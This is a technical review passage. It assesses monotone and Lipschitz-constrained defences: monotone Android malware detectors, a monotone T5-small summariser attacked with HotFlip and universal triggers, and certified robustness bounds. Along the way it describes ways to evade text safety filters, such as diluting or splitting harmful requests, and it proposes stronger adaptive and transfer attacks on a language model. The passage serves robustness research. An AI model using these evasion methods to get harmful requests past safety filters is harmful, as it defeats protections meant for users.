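Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measure the dilemma most directly in *More Is Never Less*. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps a month for retraining. The strongest attacker knew the detector's weights and could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app, always choosing the fragment that lowered the detector's score most.

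The first layer of an ordinary network adds up the contributions of all the features. If a malicious feature contributes 5 to a hidden unit and an added harmless one contributes −4, only 1 is left, and constraining the later layers can't recover the lost evidence.

Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum. An unconstrained network first turns each feature separately into a list of numbers. The detector then takes the largest value in each position across all the features. With contributions of 5 and −4, the result stays at 5. Adding features can never lower these maxima, so the detector is monotone if the final layer has non-negative weights.

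The table gives the F1 score on unmodified apps. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives the strongest attacker's success rate.

| How the detector combines features | Constrained part | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | 37.5 | 100% |
| Sum | Output layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| Sum | All layers | 13.1 | 0% |
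| Maximum | None | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Maximum | Output layer only | 38.4 | 0% |

Constraining only the output layer of the ordinary network lowered its score by 20 points and stopped no attacks. In the redesigned network, the same partial constraint stopped every attack and lowered the score by about half as much. The large unconstrained part of the redesigned network doesn't weaken the protection because it processes each feature separately, so an added feature can't change how it processes the others.

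Herzog and colleagues stress that their constrained detector scores slightly higher than the ordinary network it started from. The fairer comparison is with the same redesigned network without the constraint, which scores almost ten points higher than the constrained version. Part of that loss is unavoidable. If some malware differs from harmless apps only by lacking certain harmless features, no monotone detector can flag it without also flagging those apps.

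Retraining alone also helped a great deal. When the attacked apps were among those available for labelling each month, the unconstrained version of the new network reached an F1 score of 36.7, close to the constrained version's 38.4, and the attacker's success rate fell to 24.5 percent. A more careful attacker, who kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be picked for labelling, lowered the unconstrained version's score to 30.3, while the constrained version stayed at 38.4.

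The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues leave open how to handle attackers who remove or disguise malicious features without breaking the app. They also note that monotonicity doesn't stop someone from corrupting the training data.

### Do attacks on text fit the pattern?

Some partial constraints can do both. Spammers were adding "good words" to their messages long before language models, and universal triggers and GCG suffixes are also additions. If a filter's harm score were monotone, meaning that added text could never lower it, the filter would be immune to harmless-looking text added to dilute a harmful request. Monotone scoring can also work on sequences. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of a running program's behaviour, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious.

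But an attacker can reword text far more easily than a malware author can rewrite a program. HotFlip and many jailbreaks replace words instead of adding them, which can remove the words a filter would have recognised. Fleshman and colleagues excluded rewritten spam from their tests, and argued that forcing spammers to rewrite has some value because it takes more effort. A language model can now do the rewriting in seconds.

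Added words can also make a text less harmful. "How do I kill" sounds alarming until the user adds "a frozen program on my laptop". A monotone filter has to score the full question at least as high as its first four words, so it must either block the question or let the alarming fragment through. Negation, quotation and fiction cause the same problem. This may be part of why the constraint lowered accuracy on the 2006 emails by 14 points.

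A filter could borrow Herzog and colleagues' design by scoring each passage separately with an unconstrained model and keeping the highest score. Adding passages could then never lower the final score, which would help catch one malicious instruction buried in a long document. An attacker could still lower the score by adding reassuring words to the malicious passage, or by spreading a request over several passages that each look harmless.

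A model that writes text is harder to protect than a filter, because it has no single score that the attacker wants to lower. A HotFlip attack on a summarizer succeeds if it makes the summary worse in any way. Fleshman and colleagues met a similar problem with images, where an attacker can aim for any of several wrong labels. Their constraint made confident mistakes harder to produce, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat it.

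Cooper and colleagues' model also lacks the feature that makes the Android detector safe. Its unconstrained part is attention, which reads all the tokens together, so one added token can change the vectors of all the others before they reach the first monotone sublayer. That token can lower any semantic coordinate, and the monotone sublayers then preserve the lower value. They therefore guarantee nothing about the summary, even against an attacker who can only add text.

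## Did the monotone language model become more robust, and at what cost?

The monotone model resisted HotFlip far better than an ordinary model trained on the same data, and its summaries were slightly worse. However, HotFlip was the only attack Cooper and colleagues tested that noticeably damaged any model, and they used a weak version that depends entirely on gradients. Their results do not show whether the monotone sublayers made the model harder to damage or only made the damaging edits harder to find.

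### The models and their training

Cooper and colleagues compared three versions of T5-small. The original is the public pretrained model with no further training. The fine-tuned model has the same structure but was trained on about 150,000 more examples, drawn from the DialogSum and HighlightSum datasets and a collection of scientific abstracts. The monotone model was trained on the same examples, but with new feed-forward sublayers. The sublayers they replaced held about 24 million of the model's 60 million parameters.

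Both trained models used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. During warm-up, the learning rate climbed to its full value over the first 15 percent of training for the monotone model and the first 10 percent for the fine-tuned model. Cooper and colleagues state that both trained for seven epochs, or passes over the data, but their table of losses lists six for the fine-tuned model. If six is right, the comparison slightly understates how much the constraint hurts performance.

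They measured summary quality on 200 CNN/DailyMail news articles held out from fine-tuning and on 200 XSum articles, whose reference summaries are each one sentence.

### What the constraint cost

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, ROUGE-2 how many pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.

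| Model | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-2, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.6 | 11.9 | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.9 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| Monotone | 29.6 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 12.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the monotone model's ROUGE-L is 3 percent lower than the fine-tuned model's, and its ROUGE-2 is 8 percent lower. Its ROUGE-L is 9 percent lower than the original model's. Two thirds of that gap comes from the fine-tuning, which used no CNN/DailyMail articles and lengthened the average summary from 57 tokens to about 75.

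Cooper and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because all of them summarised the same 200 articles. A paired test, which compares the scores article by article, would remove the variation between easy and hard articles and could detect a much smaller difference. Cooper and colleagues describe such a test in their appendix but give no result for the ROUGE scores. Since the monotone model scored lower on every measure in the table, it is more likely to be slightly worse than equally good.

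The gap is clearer in the final validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training), which was 2.54 for the monotone model and 2.21 for the fine-tuned model. If these are ordinary cross-entropy losses, the monotone model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 8 percent (e^−2.54), compared with about 11 percent (e^−2.21) for the fine-tuned model. ROUGE may not show a difference like this, because a model can give each word a lower probability and still produce mostly the same words.

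Cooper and colleagues list "lossless distillation" among their contributions, but their results show a loss. Their later description of a modest trade-off is more accurate, at least for summarisation. They planned to test on a third dataset, SAMSum, but report no results for it.

### What HotFlip did

The attack replaced five tokens in each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, choosing all five swaps from a single gradient computation. An attack succeeded if it raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reference summary, by more than 10 percent.

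Cooper and colleagues don't report the loss before the attack, but dividing each model's average rise in loss by its average percentage rise gives a rough estimate:

| Model | Attack success | Average rise in loss | Average percentage rise | Estimated loss before attack | Estimated loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 0.42 | 21.3% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 0.35 | 16.2% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
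| Monotone | 19% | 0.14 | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The 10 percent threshold favours the monotone model, whose loss starts higher and so must rise by more for an attack to succeed. On a typical article, an attack that raised the loss by 0.25 would succeed against the fine-tuned model, where the threshold is about 0.22, but fail against the monotone one, where it is about 0.27. Using a percentage measure overstates the gain in robustness only a little, because the monotone model's average rise in loss was 68 percent smaller than the fine-tuned model's in percentage terms and still 60 percent smaller in absolute terms.

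The last two columns complicate the claim because, by these estimates, the monotone model predicted the reference summaries worse before the attack than the fine-tuned model did after it. The estimates are rough, since a ratio of averages isn't the same as an average of ratios. But a user who expects attacks cares about the quality of the summary under attack, and a smaller drop from a worse starting point doesn't guarantee a better summary.

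Cooper and colleagues first define a successful attack as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10 percent, but in their results they define it by the loss. They report no ROUGE scores under attack, so the published numbers don't show whether the attacked summaries actually got worse for any of the three models.

The abstract reports that attack success fell from 69 to 19 percent and calls the loss of quality marginal. The 69 percent is the original model's rate, but the loss of quality, a 3 percent fall in ROUGE-L, is relative to the fine-tuned model. Compared with the original model, the monotone model's attack success was 50 points lower and its ROUGE-L 9 percent lower. The fine-tuned model is the better comparison because it had the same training data as the monotone model. Relative to it, attack success fell by 44 points and ROUGE-L by 3 percent.

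### Triggers and jailbreaks

Cooper and colleagues also searched for universal triggers on 80 articles and tested them on 120 others. The triggers raised the loss by 0.97 percent for the original model, 0.89 percent for the fine-tuned one and 0.73 percent for the monotone one. This is the order they hoped for, but they acknowledge that the differences are too small to support a conclusion. Because the triggers barely affected even the undefended original model, the test can't show that monotonicity works as a defence.

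They suggest that such triggers may be a poor way to attack models that turn one text into another. Their search may also have been too weak, because it ran for only 50 iterations from three starting points and favoured punctuation, special characters and common words.

They write that monotone models resist "adversarial and jailbreak attacks", but they didn't test any jailbreaks. T5-small would be a poor model for such a test, because a jailbreak needs a model that would otherwise refuse. Their results provide no evidence about how monotone models handle harmful requests or instructions planted in a document.

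### One trained model of each kind

The gap between 63 and 19 percent is too large to come from the choice of articles. With 100 articles, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 53 to 72 percent for the fine-tuned model and about 13 to 28 percent for the monotone one.

Training the same network design twice can produce quite different weaknesses, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Cooper and colleagues write in their appendix that they repeated every experiment with five random seeds and reported the mean and spread, but their tables contain results for only one seed, 42, and no spread across training runs.

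They repeated the HotFlip test with two more seeds and got identical results, which they take to confirm that the improvement is stable. But they reused the same trained models, and the attack as they describe it has no random step. It picks the largest gradients and the best-aligned tokens, so it makes the same swaps every time on the same articles. The repetition shows that the code is deterministic, but how much the result would vary between separately trained monotone models is still unknown.

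### Was it monotonicity?

Cooper and colleagues argue that their gains come purely from the structure, "isolating monotonicity itself as a causal factor", but the comparison can't isolate it because the monotone model differs from the fine-tuned one in several other ways. Its new sublayers work only through the semantic axes and started near zero, whereas the fine-tuned model kept its pretrained sublayers. Either difference could make a model less sensitive to five altered tokens, even with no constraint on the sign of its weights.

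The missing control is a model with the same axes, starting point and training, but with weights in g that can be positive or negative. If HotFlip also succeeded against that model about 19 percent of the time, monotonicity would have contributed nothing. If it succeeded about 60 percent of the time, Cooper and colleagues would have a strong case that monotonicity made the model more robust.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on how to interpret transformers, is an example of such a comparison. It compares a standard transformer with five variants that have the same depth, width, number of parameters, data and training schedule, and differ only in how the feed-forward units process their inputs. One variant uses the sigmoid, which levels off for large inputs, and another uses softplus, which keeps rising. Both functions preserve order, so any difference between these two variants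 must come from the levelling off. The paper doesn't test robustness or restrict the signs of the weights. But using the same two activations inside a monotone sublayer would directly test Cooper and colleagues' explanation that the robustness comes from units that have levelled off.

Another possible explanation is that the monotone model relies on the article less than the other models do. Across the three models, the higher the estimated loss before the attack, the less the attack raised it. A summariser that ignored the article altogether would have a high loss, and HotFlip couldn't raise it at all. The monotone model's ROUGE scores show that it doesn't go that far. Deleting the article and measuring how much each model's loss rises would show how much each one relies on it.

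### Gradient masking

HotFlip may have failed against the monotone model because of gradient masking, in which the gradients lead an attack to the wrong swaps even though better ones exist.

A single semantic coordinate is enough to show the effect. The earlier sublayer, which turns a coordinate s into s + 2 × sigmoid(3s), has a slope of only about 1.01 at s = 2. Suppose one available swap would lower s from 2 to −1. Based on the gradient, the output should fall by about 3.0, but it actually falls by 4.9 because the sigmoid drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Another swap would lower a different coordinate by 4, and that coordinate passes through unchanged. If the rest of the model gives both coordinates equal weight, an attack guided by the gradient picks the second swap, even though the first has a larger effect.

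Masking has misled researchers many times. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each had argued that it withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed around the masking broke six of these completely and one partly.

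Some of those developers had hidden the gradients unintentionally, through the network's design. The monotone model could be a similar case. Cooper and colleagues attribute its robustness to weaker gradients, writing that monotonicity reduces the "stability and magnitude of exploitable gradients". If they are right, their main attack is a poor way to measure that robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Cooper and colleagues' experiments can't show whether any of them is present:

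| Warning sign | What Cooper and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| An attack that uses the gradient once beats one that recomputes it | Only an attack that uses it once |
| An attack without access to the gradients beats one with access | No comparison of this kind |
| An attack with no limit on its changes still fails sometimes | At most five swaps |
| Random search finds damaging changes that the gradient missed | No random swaps |
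| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Only one limit |

Passing all five checks wouldn't prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) constructed a defence that passes even though masking is the main source of its apparent robustness. The paper studies defences that add random noise to the network, which the monotone model doesn't do. Failing a check would still be informative, and the checks take little effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed masking in a recent image defence before its results were published. One of them plots the loss around an input, and the plot was so spiky that an attack following the gradient was unlikely to succeed.

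A failed gradient attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. In *Position*, which argues that research on attacks against language models has stalled, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that someone evaluating an image defence only has to confirm that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to damaging inputs. In text, each swap jumps from one token to another, but the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the starting point. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

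### How strong was the attack?

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger version of the attack than Cooper and colleagues did, against a classifier that read news stories character by character. It made one change at a time, recomputed the gradient on the altered text after each change, and kept the ten most promising sequences of changes at each step. A faster version applied all its changes after a single gradient computation, as Cooper and colleagues' attack does. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the faster version only to produce training examples, and described the full search as strictly stronger.

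Even in ordinary models, a single gradient is poor at predicting which token swap will work best. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their true effect on a search system. The gradient's first choice was the best token 9 percent of the time and in the true top ten 58 percent of the time. An attack that tries only the first choice therefore usually misses the best swap, and one that tests more candidates does better.

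Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much more damage an attack does when it tests more candidate replacements. They changed up to 30 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and recorded the loss of GPT-2, an older language model. The loss was 3.92 on the unaltered text and 8.52 after random replacements. It rose to 8.91 when the attack used the gradient to pick one candidate for each position, and to 11.65 when the attack used the gradient to pick 100 candidates and kept the most damaging one. Relative to random replacement, using a single candidate added about an eighth as much loss as testing 100.

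Chan and colleagues chose positions at random, whereas Cooper and colleagues targeted the five most sensitive ones, so the single-candidate attack may have been less weak on T5, though it still may not have been much stronger than random corruption. If the attack was close to random, it hardly depended on good gradients, so masked gradients can't explain much of the gap between 63 and 19 percent. The monotone model would then be genuinely better at coping with a few wrong words, which is useful but isn't the same as resisting an attacker.

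Other researchers now search much harder for successful attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran HotFlip against text-scoring models for up to 512 steps, testing 256 altered texts at each step. They found that a smaller attack budget can make models look more robust than they are.

### Tests that would settle it

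The obvious first test is random swaps. If five random replacements at the same positions also raise the monotone model's loss much less than the fine-tuned model's, the monotone model tolerates corrupted text better. If they raise its loss by about 0.14, as HotFlip did, the gradient is not helping the attacker, and only a stronger search can show how vulnerable the model is.

An attacker can do that search without gradients by proposing many swaps, running the model on each altered article and keeping whichever raises the loss most. Tamber and colleagues did this with simple typing errors and with plausible replacement words suggested by another language model, using the same number of steps and candidates as for HotFlip. Masked gradients don't protect against this kind of attack, because the attacker measures the loss directly.

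A transferred attack would use the fine-tuned model's gradients to choose the swaps, then apply them to the monotone model. The two models started from the same pretrained weights and use the same tokens, so they may well share weaknesses. If these swaps did more damage than swaps chosen with the monotone model's own gradients, that would be direct evidence of masking. If they didn't, that would be much weaker evidence against masking, since attacks often transfer badly. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), jailbreak suffixes developed on a model with half a billion parameters worked on one with 8 billion only about 6 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues describe testing whether universal triggers transfer between their models, but they don't report the results.

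An adaptive attack would target the levelled-off units. Athalye and colleagues developed a method that runs the network normally but substitutes a better-behaved function when computing the gradient. They designed it for networks with no usable gradient, but note that it can also improve the gradient of an ordinary network. Here, the attacker could compute the gradient as if every unit in the monotone sublayers still had a usable slope, then test the suggested token swaps on the real model. The attacker could also look for tokens that lower the semantic coordinates. Monotonicity keeps a unit flat only while the coordinates rise, so if Cooper and colleagues' explanation is right, swaps that lower the coordinates should do more damage than swaps that raise them.

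By 2026 some researchers treated attacks of this kind as the minimum test of a defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, reports only results against an attacker who knows the defence.

These tests would take little computing power. Cooper and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics processor, and every attack described here could run on the models they have already trained. Only the additional seeds and the control with unrestricted signs need new training. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published these tests, a replication or a monotone version of a larger language model.

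## How does limiting a network's sensitivity work, and must it cost accuracy?

Monotone sublayers keep ordered changes in order but can still enlarge them. A bound on the Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can enlarge a change in any direction, so it can provide the certificates that Cooper and colleagues' model lacks. Like monotonicity, it may also reduce the network's expressive power.

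### Why layer constants multiply

If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, together they can magnify it at most sixfold. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never magnifies a change, so its constant is 1.

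The product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *ExLipBaB* (2026) measured this overestimate in ordinary ReLU networks trained to compute the absolute value |x|. For most random starting points, the true constant was very close to 1, but the product overestimated it by almost 200 percent on average.

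Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, so developers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1. The product of the layers' constants is then also at most 1.

Residual connections complicate this. If a component F is 1-Lipschitz, x + F(x) can still double a change. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 such additions, which gives a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. One remedy is to weight the two parts, as in 0.9x + 0.1F(x), which is 1-Lipschitz whenever F is. Another is to subtract a carefully limited update:

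x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and τ is a step size. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is W's spectral norm. This is because the update is a step downhill on a convex function, and steps of this size never move two points further apart.

### Keeping spectral norms small

A developer can limit the spectral norm through the training loss, the network's formula or the optimiser. The penalty that Brau and colleagues describe is

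(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where β sets its strength and the double bars denote the size of a matrix (the square root of its summed squared entries). The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, which means that W can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their length. If W is a single number w, then with suitable settings each gradient step on the penalty replaces w with w(1 + ½(1 − w²)). Starting from 0.5, w becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Training can afford only a few such steps after each weight update, so the bound is only approximate.

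A formula can enforce the bound exactly. The simplest one divides W by its spectral norm. Another takes any square matrix θ of real numbers and computes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The resulting matrix is always orthogonal. In the 2 × 2 case, it is a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ, so training can change the angle but cannot make the matrix stretch a vector. Most of these formulas add computation only during training, because the developer can store the final matrices and run the network as usual.

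The third method starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so they stay orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would break this constraint, just as a straight step from a point on a circle leaves the circle. The optimiser keeps only the part of the step that is tangent to the surface of orthogonal matrices, then moves along the surface in that direction. LipNeXt, an image classifier with versions of over a billion parameters, uses this method.

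These methods treat a matrix's weaker directions differently. Suppose a matrix stretches three perpendicular directions by factors of 4, 1 and 0.5, and the limit is 1. Dividing by the spectral norm changes the factors to 1, 0.25 and 0.125, which weakens even the signals that were already within the limit. Making the matrix orthogonal changes them all to 1. A third option lowers only the factors above the limit, giving 1, 1 and 0.5. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) developed a fast approximation to this option in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

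Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both were about 45 percent accurate on clean images, so the 500 times lower bound did not reduce accuracy there. The classifier with the lower bound also kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew larger. However, 45 percent is a low score for this dataset, and the true Lipschitz constants may differ by less than the bounds do.

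### From a lead to a certified radius

Let M be the margin, the lead of the chosen class over the runner-up, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network's list of scores. The certified radius is

M / (L√2)

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length r moves its list of scores by a distance of at most Lr. The top score's lead over the second-highest shrinks most when the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount, Lr/√2. The lead therefore shrinks by at most Lr√2, and the decision can't change while this is less than the original lead, M.

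With M = 10 and L = 10, the radius is 10/14.1, or about 0.71. With M = 10 and L = 1,000, it is about 0.007. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee a large radius. Multiplying every score by 100, for example, multiplies both M and L by 100 and leaves the radius the same.

The formula also gives a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. The standard network in Brau and colleagues' example lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or roughly 100.

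A useful certificate requires large enough margins as well as a small constant. A 1-Lipschitz network can have tiny margins, so training has to widen them. To certify a radius of 0.5 with L = 1, the network needs a margin of about 0.71. A developer can use the hinge loss max(0, 0.71 − M), which penalises every training example whose margin M is below 0.71 and ignores the rest.

The certificate also fails if the software underestimates L. A common method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite an audit that found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified radius could still change the model's decisions.

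### Why attention has no global bound

Standard attention scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of two vectors computed from them. The input determines both the values that attention mixes and the weights it gives them. A small change in the weights changes the output more when the values are large.

Suppose each token is a single number, the score of two tokens is their product, and the text is 0, 10 and −10. The first token's scores are all zero, so it weights the three tokens equally and their average is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and the weighted average rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises the average by about 58, or 5,800 times the change. This factor grows without limit as the other tokens get larger.

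Normalisation limits the factor by keeping the tokens within a fixed range. But it can also magnify changes greatly. For example, dividing the vector (0.001, −0.001) by its standard deviation gives (1, −1), which is a thousand times larger. Software usually adds a small constant to the divisor, which caps the magnification, but the cap is high.

One repair replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two vectors. In the example, the tokens at 10 and −10 are so far from a token near 0 that they get almost no weight, and a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. However, Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. A less drastic repair keeps the dot product but rescales the scores. Dividing them by 100 in the first example would reduce the jump from 5.8 to about 0.1.

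LipsFormer changes several parts of the vision transformer. It computes attention scores from the angle between token vectors, regardless of their length. Its normalisation centres each vector without dividing by the standard deviation, and it weights the residual connections.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) instead turns attention into a downhill step, like the residual layer above. The layer subtracts a small multiple of the attention output from the token. In the example with 10 and −10, the largest multiple allowed is 2/10², or 0.02. A token at 0 stays there, while a token at 0.1 moves to 0.1 − 0.02 × 5.75, or about −0.015, so the gap between the two possible values shrinks from 0.1 to 0.015. This guarantee requires the layer to use the same matrix for scoring tokens and for computing the values it mixes, whereas ordinary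 attention learns separate ones.

Newhouse and colleagues have trained whole transformers with an enforced bound on their sensitivity. But according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

### Which functions does the bound rule out?

A 1-Lipschitz network can't compute 3x, because that function triples every change in its input. The constraint is meant to exclude such functions, and a developer who wants a looser bound can multiply the network's output by a constant. The more useful question is whether the network can still compute every 1-Lipschitz function.

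Ordinary stacks of ReLU layers can't compute |x| if each layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1. The usual way to compute |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each of these vectors has length √2, so the product of the layer constants is 2. Dividing both vectors by √2 brings each layer's constant down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

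Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that, however many layers it has, a network must be linear if it meets three conditions. Every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the activation is ReLU, the sigmoid or any other non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz function applied to one number at a time, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. This is because ReLU blocks the gradient of every unit with a negative input, and later layers can't make up the loss without a weight matrix whose norm exceeds 1.

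Their replacement is GroupSort, the kind of activation that Nolte and colleagues' monotone networks use, which sorts numbers within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its full length. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly:

1. The first layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2), so it outputs x/√2 and −x/√2.
2. Sorting puts the larger number first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
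3. The output layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2), so it adds |x|/2 and |x|/2.

Both weight vectors have length 1. The advantage also showed up in training. Anil and colleagues trained networks to fit cones with a slope of 1, with a perfect fit scoring 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, networks that sorted pairs scored 0.88, and networks that sorted the whole layer scored 1.00.

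Residual connections let sensitivity-limited ReLU networks approximate more functions. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the downhill layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and τ = 2, the same layer takes two numbers and outputs the larger followed by the smaller, so it can reproduce GroupSort. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. These functions include the maximum, which monotone ReLU networks can't approximate closely.

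The main proofs for GroupSort, residual networks and transformers share a method. They show that for any two inputs, some network in the family matches the target function at both, and that the family contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Taking maxima and minima of enough of these matching networks gives a network that is close to the target everywhere.

| Theorem | Functions it covers | Main limits |
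|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, GroupSort | 1-Lipschitz, one output, on a closed and bounded set of inputs | After the first layer, limits the sum of absolute weights in each row instead of the spectral norm; any depth |
| Murari and colleagues, first theorem | The same, for ordinary straight-line distance | Any width and depth; no explicit limit on the first linear map |
| Murari and colleagues, second theorem | The same | Width fixed at the number of inputs plus three; any depth; extra linear maps between layers |
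| Furuya and colleagues, transformer | One output computed from a token and its context, 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, on bounded inputs | Any width and depth; first and last linear maps have no explicit limits; step sizes hard to calculate |

These approximation theorems don't cover some of the networks people build. Anil and colleagues found spectral-norm limits easier to train with, but left open whether GroupSort networks under those limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Murari and colleagues' first theorem doesn't cover residual networks that also limit the spectral norm of the first linear map, as existing ones usually do. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Anil and colleagues' proof allows any number of sorting steps, whereas ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function with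 two layers. Constrained networks might therefore need to be deeper.

Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a distribution of tokens and measure the distance between two contexts by how far the tokens must move on average. If one token in a text of 1,000 moves by a distance of 5, the context moves by only 0.005, and the output can change by at most 0.005 × C, where C is a constant that limits the network's sensitivity. Measuring distance this way makes the guarantee independent of the text's length. But C can be any fixed number, and the worst-case constant of their deep transformer depends on its number of layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small effect.

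The restriction to one output matters more for language models than for classifiers. A classifier can use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. The lead M can then shrink by 2 instead of √2 for each unit of input change, so the certified radius falls only from M/√2 to M/2. A sublayer of T5-small outputs a vector of 512 numbers for each token, and later layers use all of them. Murari and colleagues can approximate 1-Lipschitz functions with several outputs, but the approximating network may not be 1-Lipschitz itself. Furuya and colleagues expect that fully extending the result to several outputs will need new methods, because two vectors have no natural maximum.

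### A classifier needs only the right boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that constraining a network's Lipschitz constant does not reduce its expressive power for classification. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so dividing every score by the same positive number leaves its decisions unchanged. Dividing the scores of any ordinary network with Lipschitz constant L by L therefore gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and the same resistance to attack.

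They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce essentially any boundary between two classes, however jagged. One such function is the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because moving the input by 1 can't change that distance by more than 1. Its certificates are the best possible because they equal the true distance to the nearest input with a different decision.

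Dividing the output by L does not make the network more robust, though. A network with M = 10 and L = 1,000 becomes one with M = 0.01 and L = 1, and the radius is still 0.007. A larger certified radius requires a boundary further from the data, and the loss function determines how strongly training favours such a boundary.

For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the standard cross-entropy loss is

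log(1 + e^(−τyf))

where f is the network's score and τ is now a setting called the temperature, usually left at 1. An ordinary network can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its scores. In one run on handwritten digits, Béthune and colleagues saw the spectral norm of the weights grow fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed at about 99 percent. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so it has to choose which examples get large scores.

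The temperature τ determines whether training favours wider margins or accuracy. At τ = 1, raising an easy example's score from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.19, while moving a misclassified hard example from −0.1 to 0.1, which corrects it, lowers the loss by only 0.10. Training therefore tends to widen margins on easy examples rather than correct hard ones. At τ = 100, the first change barely lowers the loss and the second lowers it by 10, so training concentrates on accuracy. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature is partly responsible for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks.

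Their experiments support this. Like Nolte and colleagues' network, their 1-Lipschitz network memorised random labels for the CIFAR-100 photographs, with 99.96 percent accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with its real labels, a small network of 400,000 weights reached 88.2 percent on held-out images after they tuned the loss for accuracy. The best ordinary networks are more accurate but much larger. When Béthune and colleagues tuned the loss to favour robustness instead, accuracy on unaltered images fell, a drop that the Lipschitz bound alone had not caused.

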